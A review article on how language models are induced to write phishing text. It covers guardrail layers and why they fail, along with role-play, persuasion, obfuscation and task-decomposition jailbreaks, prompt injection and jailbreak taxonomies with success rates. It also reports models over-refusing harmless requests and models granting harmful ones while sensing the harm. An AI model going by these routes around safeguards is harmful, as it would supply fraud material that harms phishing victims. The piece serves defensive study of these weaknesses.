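# How adversaries get phishing text from language models, and how the routes past safeguards are classified

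## What is phishing text, and what is supposed to stop a model from writing it?

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get a person to give up information or money, or to take another harmful action such as installing malicious software. The glossary of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several definitions. The narrowest covers fraudulent solicitations by email or website in which the sender poses as a legitimate business or reputable person. A wider one covers any computer-based trick that gets people to disclose sensitive personal information. Both apply regardless of who or what writes the message. People wrote phishing messages for most of the history of phishing, but a large language model, a program that produces text in response to written instructions (prompts), can now write them too. The companies that develop these models try to prevent this,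 though adversaries still obtain phishing text. Any measure meant to prevent it is called a guardrail, whether it involves training a model to refuse, filtering its output or monitoring users' accounts.

### The parts of a phishing message

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 studies of phishing and language models, divides a phishing message into four parts. The pretext is the invented situation or identity behind the message, such as a payment company that has supposedly suspended the recipient's account. The requested action is what the message asks the recipient to do, in this case confirm the account details. The persuasive cue gives the recipient a reason to comply, often a short deadline. The artifact, usually a link, makes the action possible.

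A language model can write the first three parts unaided. It can also write out a link, but somebody has to register the address behind it, build the page that collects the passwords and deliver the message to its targets. Results about phishing text therefore cover only one component of an attack. Chen and colleagues leave these other steps out of their review.

The same four parts appear in several channels. Email is the most studied. Phishing by text message is called smishing, and phishing by telephone is called vishing. For vishing, a model can supply either a script or live replies that speech software reads aloud. In quishing, the link is inside a QR code, so the recipient cannot read the address before scanning it.

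The channel affects how the parts fit together. An email has to make its whole case in one message, while a phone call can build it up over many turns. When Chen and colleagues scored model-written phishing for six principles of persuasion, multi-turn voice scripts scored highest on all six, followed by emails and then single-turn voice scripts. The score for social proof (the appeal to what other people do) was 0.19 in single-turn scripts and 0.83 in multi-turn ones. Reciprocity, the offer of help that invites something in return, rose from 0.24 in the first turn of a call to 0.61 in the sixth. The scripts and emails came from different datasets and generation procedures, so the channel may not fully explain the gap between them.

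Whether a message works also depends on who opens it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2023) summarises NIST research on the Phish Scale, a rating method that attributes clicking to the cues a reader can observe in the message and to the reader's own context. A fake invoice is more dangerous to someone who is expecting a real one, but a model asked to write it has no information about that reader.

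### The layers around a hosted model

Most people use a hosted model, which runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud company, and reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). The safeguards meant to stop these users from getting a phishing message are, in order, the model's own training, filters on its input and output, and account monitoring.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which developers typically use datasets of harmful requests to train models to refuse (Heiding and Lermen, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 2025). Human raters, or other AI models acting as raters, judge the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists attempts to create fraudulent content among the things that the company's model Claude learns to recognise. Refusal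 training produces a learned tendency, stored in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), rather than a fixed rule, so role-play, disguised wording and split requests can get past it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, treats this kind of training as the first line of defence but judges it not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

The second layer is a separate program, a classifier, that reads the prompt, the answer or both. Google's paper describes such monitors as standard for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. Several can run alongside a conversation, each looking for one type of violation. When one flags a likely attempt to produce spam, for example, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that steers the model's behaviour) or, in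 a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Intent screening means checking prompts or conversations for a harmful purpose before the output reaches anyone, which is possible only if the service can see the prompts.

Filters slow the service down, use computing power, and sometimes block harmless work. Google's researchers therefore favour probes, small classifiers that examine the model's internal numerical states instead of running a second model over the text. Filters also differ between products built on hosted models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that providers document, notes that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents supports checks on input, output and tool use, but that the developer of each application writes the rules. OpenAI also recommends measures such as verifying customers' identities and having a person review outputs, but does not require them.

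A filter adds less to a model's own refusals when both fail on the same requests, and there is evidence that they tend to. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) recorded both model compliance and monitor scores on 647 graded series of requests, and its main finding is in its title. Suppose the model wrongly granted one phishing request in ten and the filter missed one in ten. If the two failed independently, only one request in a hundred would get through. A filter that mainly stops what the model would have refused anyway adds much less protection than that.

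Providers also monitor accounts over longer periods, looking for patterns that no single prompt would reveal. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for signs of account-level abuse. It also looks for unusual spikes in activity and compares its own records with outside reports of abuse. Sanctions range from a warning to termination of the account. Between July and December 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts for violations of all kinds and reversed about 1,500 of those bans after some 36,000 appeals.

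One case from OpenAI shows what this layer can add. Users were drafting persuasive emails in several languages to academic and industry contacts, with subject lines and style fitted to local norms. The emails alone were close to ordinary business correspondence, but the wider activity included requests about detecting antivirus software and setting up network-scanning tools, and OpenAI disabled the accounts. This layer's weakness is that a provider may not know who the user is. Businesses that build on Anthropic's API can choose to send an identifier for each of their customers, which helps Anthropic pinpoint violations more precisely.

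Much of this protection disappears with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download and run without the developer's monitoring. The filters and account records belong to the hosting service, and an adversary running the model on a private computer has no reason to install filters. Refusal training remains because it is part of the parameters, but the adversary can alter those too. Chen and colleagues describe studies that trained models further on collections of phishing messages, which takes suitable data and considerably more effort than writing a prompt. They also observe that self-hosted models, and models with weak refusal training, can be vulnerable to openly malicious instructions. The evidence on retraining is fairly old in AI terms, since several of the studies used GPT-2, a model from 2019.

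### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and requests that a model simply grants

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its guardrails are meant to prevent. The person typing it is the adversary, and the eventual victim is someone else. People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which the adversary plants instructions in material that a model reads on another person's behalf.

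In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction instead of assessing the CV. This can happen because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore doubts that developers will ever fully eliminate the problem.

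Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, complained in a March 2024 post that people were using it for jailbreaking. His post is the usual reference for the distinction between the two (Willison, 2024). By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else. However, the security firm Pillar Security points out that OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of threats, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, so a count of "prompt injection" incidents based on either catalogue may include jailbreaks.

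Someone who wants a model to write a phishing message can ask it directly and doesn't need to inject instructions. Injection matters more at the receiving end, where AI tools read incoming mail. Heiding and Lermen cite a case in which hidden text in an email triggered false security warnings in the recipient's mail service.

Models sometimes grant plain requests for phishing messages. Heiding and Lermen included such requests, with no story or justification, among the prompts they tested. In one example, an assistant wrote the message without a refusal or a warning, although the request openly stated that the purpose was to cheat people out of money. Heiding and Lermen's scoring rule labels every such answer "jailbroken", which is an odd term when the adversary used no trick. The rule also counts a phishing message with an educational disclaimer as a failure, and an answer that steers the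 conversation towards defending against phishing as a refusal. This scoring is sensible for measuring how much harmful text models produce. It is less helpful for working out why they produce it, because the same label applies whether or not anyone tried to mislead the model.

When a model grants a request for phishing text outright, it may not have recognised the request as phishing, or it may have recognised it and written the message anyway, a failure known as the enforcement gap. The finished message looks the same in both cases, but better recognition helps only in the first.

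### Why the line is hard to draw

A phishing message can use exactly the same words as a real notice from a bank. Both report suspicious activity, ask the customer to do something, set a deadline and supply a link. They differ in whether the activity is real and who controls the linked page, and a model asked to draft the notice can check neither. Heiding and Lermen conclude that content alone does not generally reveal intention, since "malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form".

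Chen and colleagues found that in human-written text, phishing scored higher than harmless messages on every pair of persuasion principles they reported. In model-written text, most of this difference disappeared because models make harmless messages more persuasive too. For liking, the appeal to warmth and friendliness, the median score was higher in model-written than in human-written text by 0.699 for phishing and 0.807 for harmless messages. A persuasive tone is therefore poor evidence of bad intent in model-written text.

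There are also legitimate reasons to want a phishing message. Organisations commission simulated phishing, in which their own staff receive realistic but harmless imitations as training. California's *Phishing Awareness & Simulation Program Guide* recommends running these simulations regularly across the whole workforce, on the grounds that annual training courses rarely change what people do in the moment. Researchers study how staff behave during such exercises, as NIST's *Phishing* page explains. In their own experiment, Heiding and Lermen sent model-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers who had agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour, and anyone who clicked arrived at a page explaining the study. A criminal could have sent the same emails with a link to a different page.

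This capacity to serve both legitimate and harmful purposes is called dual use. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which accompanied the first draft of the company's rules for model behaviour, used phishing as an example. A security company may want phishing emails to train the classifiers that protect its customers, and scammers may want the same emails. Under the draft rules, the model should also refuse to help someone get away with shoplifting, but should help a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for. OpenAI accepts that a thief could pose as the shopkeeper, and regards that as human misuse to be dealt with later through the user's account.

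Written policies have the same problem. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits generating content for phishing and social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain information or access. Its exception for authorised security testing appears in the section on compromising computer systems, not in the section on fraud, which mentions phishing. A firm that runs phishing simulations on its staff could reasonably be unsure which section applies. Anthropic also tells users that being blocked does not necessarily mean they have broken the rules, which amounts to admitting that its filters stop some legitimate work.

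Providers have responded by checking the person as well as the text. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, security professionals can get looser safeguards by proving their identity and, for the more offensive kinds of work, their credentials. The program covers penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and the imitation of real attackers, though its list of permitted work does not name phishing simulation. Requests with stated malicious intent are prohibited at every level, and approved users may still find allowed work blocked. OpenAI has a similar scheme, based on identity and trust checks, that bars dual-use activity when the intent is malicious. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* page says that such checks will not prevent all misuse.

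Outside these programs, a model has only the user's word. Trainers and criminals can both say they have permission, so an unverified claim does not distinguish them. If a developer has the model accept such claims, it will help anyone willing to type one, but if the model ignores them, it will turn away trainers too.

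## Why do role-play, disguised wording and split requests get past a refusal?

A model that refuses a plain request for a phishing message may write it when the request is set inside a story, reworded or split into parts. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that safety training fails for two reasons, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and later work has built on this explanation.

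### Two ways for safety training to fail

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model for several purposes. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an adversary can write a request in which a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text so far. Because instruction training penalises refusing harmless instructions and pretraining penalises improbable text, the model may comply even though the request resembles those it learned to refuse.

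Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model has abilities that its safety training does not cover. Pretraining uses far more text, and far more varied text, than safety training does, so the model may understand a request in an unusual form without having been trained to refuse requests in that form. It then treats the request like any other instruction.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by using them to design attacks. They tried 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. On 32 harmful prompts drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, at least one method succeeded for every prompt on every model. They then ran the three best methods on 317 prompts they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of these with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, however poor, and the models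 are now more than three years old, so the rates are only of historical interest.

One method gave the model instructions that conflicted with refusing, and it worked on 25% of the 32 prompts with GPT-4. When the researchers kept the layout but reversed the instructions to encourage caution, the success rate fell to zero. The method therefore depended on the conflicting instructions, and the odd format had no effect on its own.

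Every role-play attack failed against Claude v1.3, which its developer had apparently trained against harmful role-play. But the training also made the model less useful, because it refused a harmless request presented as role-play. Other kinds of attack still worked.

Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, so a larger model trained on the same rewards would have the same conflict. They pointed to the training method behind GPT-4's predecessor InstructGPT, which penalises the model for drifting too far from its pretrained version and so deliberately balances safety against staying close to pretraining. Mismatched generalisation could even get worse with size, since GPT-4 understood and answered some disguised requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand. Wei and colleagues therefore argued for safety-capability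 parity. Under this principle, safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter built on a weaker model can't flag a request it can't understand.

### Later evidence from inside models

Outside researchers could not inspect the internals of GPT-4 and Claude, so Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly, by looking at which attacks worked. Later researchers turned to open-weight models, whose internal activity anyone can record.

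Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured whether a model registers a request as harmful separately from whether it is about to refuse. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers averaged these vectors over 300 harmful prompts, subtracted the average over 300 harmless ones, and scaled the difference to length one:

v = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless) / length of that difference

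The result is a direction, and a new prompt's position along it shows how strongly the prompt activates whatever separates the two groups. The direction tracks harmfulness when it is taken at the end of the user's instruction, and refusal when it is taken slightly later, just before the model begins its answer. These two directions nearly coincide in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, but are almost independent in its late layers, where a prompt can therefore activate one without the other.

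Chua and colleagues then looked at three types of successful jailbreak. Prompts that gave the model a persona activated the harmfulness direction but suppressed the refusal direction. Prompts that reworded the request pushed harmfulness below the level of harmless prompts but left the refusal direction active. Prompts that disguised the request in another format suppressed both directions and looked much like harmless prompts.

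This fits the 2023 explanation fairly well. With a persona, the model seems to detect the harm but comply anyway, as competing objectives would predict, and this resembles the enforcement gap. With a disguised request, the model fails to detect the harm, as mismatched generalisation would predict. The reworded prompts are harder to classify. They still activated the refusal direction, yet the model answered, so an active refusal direction evidently does not guarantee a refusal.

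The harmfulness signal came back once the model started writing. For each type of jailbreak, its peak during the answer was strong for the persona and reworded prompts and moderate for the disguised ones. By then the model had begun to comply, and it continued despite the signal. Chua and colleagues trained models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals would activate together, both while reading the prompt and while writing the answer. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on another small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. This supports the idea that attacks work partly by exploiting the separation between the two signals.

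Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in a text. Jailbreaks suppressed some heads in the early layers, while others in the middle layers kept responding to the harmful content. When the researchers themselves suppressed eight of the vulnerable heads, the model went from refusing every request in the test to answering over 95% of them. They caution that this is one sufficient way to defeat a refusal, and that real attacks may use others. Their sample was also narrow, because the analysis rests on the attacks that turned a refusal into a successful jailbreak. Of about 10,000 attempts, only 378 did so on one model and 176 on the other.

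*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct support for competing objectives. It identifies "safety heads", whose removal makes jailbreaks more successful, and "continuation heads", whose removal makes them less successful. On one set of harmful prompts, a jailbreak succeeded 16% of the time against Llama-2-7B. Amplifying three continuation heads raised this to 64.2%, and amplifying three safety heads lowered it to 4.4%. The tendencies to continue a text and to refuse seem to compete inside this model, and fairly small changes determine whether it refuses.

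Developers have begun training models to reason about safety rules before they answer. This helps, but in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that models trained to imitate the safety reasoning of stronger ones can keep unsafe behaviour from their pretrained version. This is roughly what one would expect if safety training adds a new tendency without removing the old ones. All this internal evidence comes from open-weight models, mostly small ones, and leading closed models may differ in ways that outsiders cannot check.

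### Role-play and claimed permission

In role-play, the user still asks for a phishing message but changes the situation around the request. The user may give the model a character to play, adopt an identity, or present the whole exchange as fiction. Another version is claimed permission, in which the user says that somebody has authorised the request, for example as part of a staff training exercise.

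Asking a model to play a fictional character undermines the assumption that it will answer as the assistant its developer trained. A pretrained model can continue text in almost any voice, and later training teaches it to favour one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how firmly models keep to that character. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles and compared the internal activity that each role produced. The activity varied mainly with how assistant-like the role was, with roles such as consultant and reviewer at one end and fantastical ones such as ghost and bard at the other. The models' default behaviour lay close to the assistant-like end.

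Lu and colleagues then tested models on 1,100 pairs, each combining a harmful question with a persona chosen to make the model likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without a persona, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with one. In two of the models, they then kept internal activity from moving further than usual from the assistant end. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of general ability. Because the prompts were the same in both conditions, the departure from the default character must be part of the cause, but it can't be all of it, since many harmful answers remained. The choice of character also matters, because an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

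Claimed permission probably works differently from role-play. A security trainer is a professional, so a request from one gives the model little reason to leave its default character. The safeguard depends instead on the user telling the truth. A model that accepts a false claim may be following its developer's policy correctly, so stronger refusal training would mostly make it refuse real trainers.

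Social pressure can also work without any claim of permission. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study of one older model, GPT-4o mini, tested whether techniques that persuade people also work on language models. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasive wording raised the model's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.4% to 72.1%.

The main study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Every request was for help making one of six regulated drugs or drug ingredients. For each of seven principles of persuasion, the researchers wrote one prompt that applied the principle and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran 500 conversations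 for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in all. Another language model graded the answers as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

Persuasion raised overall compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. It increased compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19 of them.

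| Principle | What it appeals to | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts or officials | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Consistency with earlier agreement | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise or similarity | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | What others do | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | Shared identity | 23% | 45% |

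The control prompts for social proof, which did not apply the principle, obtained more compliance than the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. The setting of a request evidently matters a great deal, whether or not the request contains a recognised persuasion technique. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how each prompt expressed its principle.

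The overall rates of 35.3% and 51.3% are not estimates of how often models grant harmful requests in general, because the researchers deliberately chose substances that models neither always refused nor always helped with. This choice makes an effect easier to detect, since a small change would not show up if models always refused the request.

The effect of persuasion fell from about 39 percentage points in the preliminary study to 16 in the main study, which reflects a change of task as well as a change of models. The preliminary study used an easier request, asking the model to insult the user. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* presents the smaller effect as a sign that newer models are harder to sway. That may well be right, and Meincke and colleagues report that the reasoning models sometimes identified a persuasion attempt while working through their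 answers.

Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works. They favour the explanation that models learn social habits from training text, which contains many examples of people deferring to experts, returning favours and treating members of their own group leniently. In this account, human raters then strengthen those habits by rewarding answers that seem polite and cooperative. This is close to competing objectives, because social habits are part of what competes with refusal.

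The Wharton experiments did not test requests for phishing messages, and none of the seven principles exactly matches claimed permission. Authority is the closest, and its effect was among the smaller ones, at ten percentage points. Claiming permission also gives the model a legitimate reason to help, which mentioning an expert does not. The effect on phishing requests could be larger or smaller than the Wharton figures suggest.

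Role-play usually leaves the request for a deceptive message in plain language inside the story, so a filter can judge the requested text and disregard the fiction. Chua and colleagues' result for personas suggests that the model's internal harmfulness signal also survives. Claimed permission is harder to judge, because a real trainer would openly ask for the same thing. A defender can still check whether the claim fits the details of the request. For example, someone who says they are training their own staff has little reason to want a message addressed to a bank's customers. But a good fit doesn't prove the claim, and confirming the permission requires information from outside the conversation.

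### Obfuscation and neutral wording

Obfuscation changes how a request looks but keeps its purpose. The adversary may put the text into an unusual form that the model can still interpret, or leave out the words that reveal the purpose. For example, a request for a phishing email can become a request for an account notice, with no mention of fraud or deception.

The safeguard fails here because it depends on harmful requests resembling the examples in its training data, and those examples may be a poor guide. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined collections of harmful prompts that researchers use to evaluate model safety, and found that they overuse words with obviously negative associations, so much that many entries nearly duplicate one another. A model could do well on such a test by reacting to those words, which real adversaries have no reason to use.

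Training on harmful examples can also teach a model to refuse because of harmless wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed only the harmful part of harmful training requests, leaving harmless requests with much of the original wording. A version of Llama 3 without refusal training refused 3.63% of these harmless requests. After training on the harmful examples alone, it refused all of them. When the training mix also included ordinary harmless questions with normal answers, it still refused 71.37%. The rate dropped to 45.38% for the harmless requests that shared the least with the harmful originals, so similarity of content and wording accounted for much of the refusal.

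A phishing request in the training data, such as one for a fake bank alert, has a harmful purpose but also contains ordinary customer-service language. If the model learns to refuse because of that language, it may turn away a bank employee who wants a real alert, the kind of error Xue and colleagues demonstrated. If it learns to refuse only because of words such as "fake", it may help a criminal who uses neutral wording instead.

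Their attempted remedy reduced one error but increased the other. They replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 that closely matched the wording of the harmful ones. The refusal rate on a set of everyday questions fell from 57.22% to 21.11%, while attack success on a set of harmful requests rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. That is a good exchange for most users, but some of the protection had apparently come from refusing too much. The researchers detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so the attack figures count any answer without such a phrase, even if it was useless to an attacker.

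The way refusals are written in the training data may also contribute. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated training refusals into the statement of refusal and the reason given for it, and found that formulaic openings can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues, even when the opening contains no explicit refusal. Training on explanations might direct the model towards why a request is harmful, though the model can only apply that reason if the request contains enough information to reveal the harm.

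There is a theoretical limit to how well filters on a model's output can counter disguised requests, even though they check the finished text. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that permits or blocks each output according to its meaning. Suppose it permits some texts of a given maximum length and blocks others. For any blocked text, some reversible transformation turns it into a permitted one. If the model can apply that transformation and the user can undo it, the permitted text gives the user the same content, so a consistent filter must block it too. The same argument applies to every other permitted text, so the filter must either permit everything or block everything.

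The proof is correct, but it relies on strong assumptions. The model must carry out any transformation the user describes without errors, and the filter must treat every output as suspect because some user might be able to decode it. A practical filter can block outputs it can't interpret, though this would hinder some legitimate users. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result does not cover systems that examine inputs and outputs together.

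Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a classifier that judges the answer in the context of the request. According to the paper, coded language and substituted words can look innocent when the answer is read alone, but are easier to identify beside the instruction that produced them. The user has to tell the model about the code somehow, and the classifier can use that instruction as evidence.

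*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that language models can be built for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This gives some formal support to the worry behind safety-capability parity, that a model can understand requests which an external filter cannot. The proof concerns specially constructed models, so it does not show that filters for today's chatbots must fail, or how often they would.

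A disguised format is easier to notice than neutral wording, because legitimate users seldom need an unusual format to ask for an email. The model also has to recover the meaning of a disguised request to answer it, which may be why Chua and colleagues saw some harmfulness signal return during writing. Neutral wording may leave nothing suspicious in the request or the answer, since a phishing message can be identical to a real bank notice. A defender can look for a mismatch between the user and the organisation named as the sender, but many people write on behalf of organisations, including freelancers and advertising agencies.

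### Task decomposition

In task decomposition, the adversary splits the job into parts and asks for each separately. Each part is harmless on its own, so no request needs a false story or unusual wording. This gets past safeguards that rely on finding the harm in a single request or answer.

Glukhov and colleagues explain why the problem is more than a matter of poor filters. Write a harmful text w as

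w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a harmless part and S is the structure that combines them. A filter that reads one output at a time sees e₁ and must decide whether to permit it. Its decision cannot depend on whether the user has also obtained e₂, or on S, which may exist only in the user's head. To prevent w, the filter would therefore have to block at least one of the parts for everyone, including all the people who want that part for an innocent purpose. Making the filter more accurate does not help, because it already classifies every part correctly.

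Even a filter that permits only two different answers lets information through, because each answer can convey one binary digit, and enough digits can spell out any text. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that only a filter with a single permitted output could completely prevent such leakage, and a model restricted in that way would be useless.

They also point out an important weakness in the argument, which is that the adversary has to know S, the structure for combining the parts. Any text can be broken down into letters, and no model can refuse to output letters, but someone who already knows which letters to combine has learned nothing from the model. Decomposition is a threat only when the adversary already knows how to combine the parts but lacks some of the information in them.

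Anyone with an email account has seen how a phishing message combines a pretext, a request and a deadline. These parts are not very difficult to write, so a fluent adversary may gain little from a model beyond speed. The gain is greater for someone who writes in a foreign language or wants many different versions. An adversary can also have the model write an innocent account notice and then add the false link themselves, which is simpler than splitting the text across requests and keeps the only harmful part out of the model.

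*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) treats decomposition as a problem of information leakage. It measures how much a series of answers helps an adversary infer the forbidden content, rather than judging whether each answer is permitted. The paper defines a limit on this leakage and describes a mechanism that guarantees it by adding randomness to the responses. The guarantee makes the responses less useful, because limiting what an adversary can infer also limits what an ordinary user can learn.

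An adversary can also split a task between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The adversary can give the difficult part to a capable model and the harmful part to a weaker model with poor refusal training. Neither model could complete the task alone, because the capable one would refuse and the weaker one lacks the skill.

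The researchers' clearest test involved writing code with a deliberate security flaw, using 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. GPT-4 judged whether the code both worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Splitting the task but giving all the parts to the same model made almost no difference for either model, so the gain came from combining models with different strengths.

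The advantage was much smaller for some other pairs. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model that complied more readily, reached 25% alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus. All these models are now old, and open-weight models have improved greatly since 2024. An adversary therefore has a more capable weak model to combine with a frontier model, and may not need the frontier model at all for an easy task such as writing an email. Jones and colleagues also found that combinations produced manipulative tweets at higher rates than single models did. Writing such tweets resembles phishing more closely than the code task does, though the two still differ.

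Jones and colleagues showed that a model can contribute to harm even when it behaves as intended. The capable model properly answered a harmless request, so better refusal training for that model would not have helped.

A model may miss the purpose of a split request even when it has all the parts. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* In short contexts, the average safety rate was 100% when a harmful aim was explicit but 52–60% when the model had to infer it from fragments. Models could generally piece together harmless aims split in the same way, so failure to understand does not fully explain the gap. More reasoning before the answer narrowed the gap but did not close it.

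When all the parts of a split request arrive in one conversation, the model has complete evidence of intent but fails to act on it. If the parts are spread across separate conversations, each one contains only a harmless fragment, and the intent is visible only when the fragments are considered together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that split requests get past detectors that check one prompt at a time, while monitoring across a user's requests shows promise.

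Such monitoring requires the provider to know which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines adversaries who spread their requests over accounts the provider cannot connect and who try again after a refusal. It concludes that the provider cannot combine strong protection with few refusals of innocent users unless it has an independent source of information or control, such as a reliable way to link the accounts. If the adversary produces some of the parts with an open-weight model on their own computer, the provider has no record of those parts.

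## How have jailbreaks in general been classified?

Role-play, obfuscation and task decomposition make up one of many classifications of jailbreaks that researchers have proposed. The classifications mostly cover the same attacks but sort them by different properties, such as the prompt's wording, how someone produced it, the weakness it exploits or the harm that follows. The best classification depends on the purpose. A developer retraining a model needs to know why it failed, whereas an organisation running a benchmark needs categories that two people would apply in the same way.

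### By the form of the prompt, or the habits of testers

Early schemes classified jailbreaks by what the prompt looked like. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), Yi Liu and colleagues sorted prompts that people had shared online into ten techniques in three families: pretending, which sets up a fiction; attention shifting, which buries the request in another task; and privilege escalation, which presents the model as running with special permissions. Anyone can apply such a scheme by reading the prompt, without access to the model, and later work still uses much of its vocabulary.

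The main weakness of classifying jailbreaks by form is that it reveals little about the attacker's purpose, an objection that *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) makes to most existing classifications. A role-play prompt that asks for a phishing email and one that asks for malicious software would fall into the same category. The paper instead has several models vote on which class of cyberattack a harmful prompt belongs to, with phishing as one of the classes. A security team can learn from the class what the attacker wanted, but not how the request got past the safeguard, so it would still need another classification for that.

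For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski interviewed people who try to make language models misbehave, and derived 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews. The strategies fall into five groups: language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fictionalising and stratagems. Interviews can capture habits, such as trying again, that a scheme based on the wording of single prompts would miss.

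However, the people interviewed were mostly curious testers, and the study defines their activity as non-malicious. A tester may enjoy finding an ingenious route past a safeguard, but someone who wants phishing emails to send has no reason to prefer that to an easy one. The list is therefore better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals do.

### By how somebody produced the prompt

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, sorted 17 attacks into six families by how the attacker produces the prompt, then tested whether the families predict anything. They ran the attacks against nine models using 160 forbidden questions, ten for each of 16 categories that they drew up from five providers' usage policies. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each attack had succeeded. The researchers then repeated the attacks with eight defences, first one at a time and then all together.

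The ranges below run from the least to the most successful attack in each family, with each attack's success averaged over the models the researchers tested it on.

| Family | Source of the jailbreak | Success with no added defence | Success with all eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-based | Prompts collected from the internet | 43–62% | 0% |
| Obfuscation-based | Translation, encoding or substituted words | 16–63% | 2–36% |
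| Heuristic-based | Automated search, usually starting from known jailbreaks | 58–87% | 0% |
| Feedback-based | Repeated revision guided by the model's responses or internal signals | 45–65% | 2–19% |
| Fine-tuning-based | A second model trained to write jailbreaks | 34–56% | 0–4% |
| Generation-parameter-based | Changed output settings, with the question left alone | 68% | Not reported |

Without defences, the most successful attack was a heuristic one, but all three heuristic attacks failed once the defences were in place. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier, was enough on its own to cut their success rates to 1% or less. Chu and colleagues explain that these attacks start from a fixed stock of known jailbreaks, so their prompts resemble one another and differ from ordinary requests. Feedback-based attacks don't need such a starting point, and most of them produce more varied and natural text.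 The attack that held up best, at 36%, was an obfuscation attack that substituted harmless-looking synonyms, which fits the earlier point that neutral wording gives a filter little to detect.

The best argument for sorting jailbreaks by production method is that an attack's family gives some indication of whether a filter will stop it, which its raw success rate does not. However, the defence test measured only how often attacks slipped past a defence and how often they succeeded, so it does not show how many ordinary requests the same eight defences would block.

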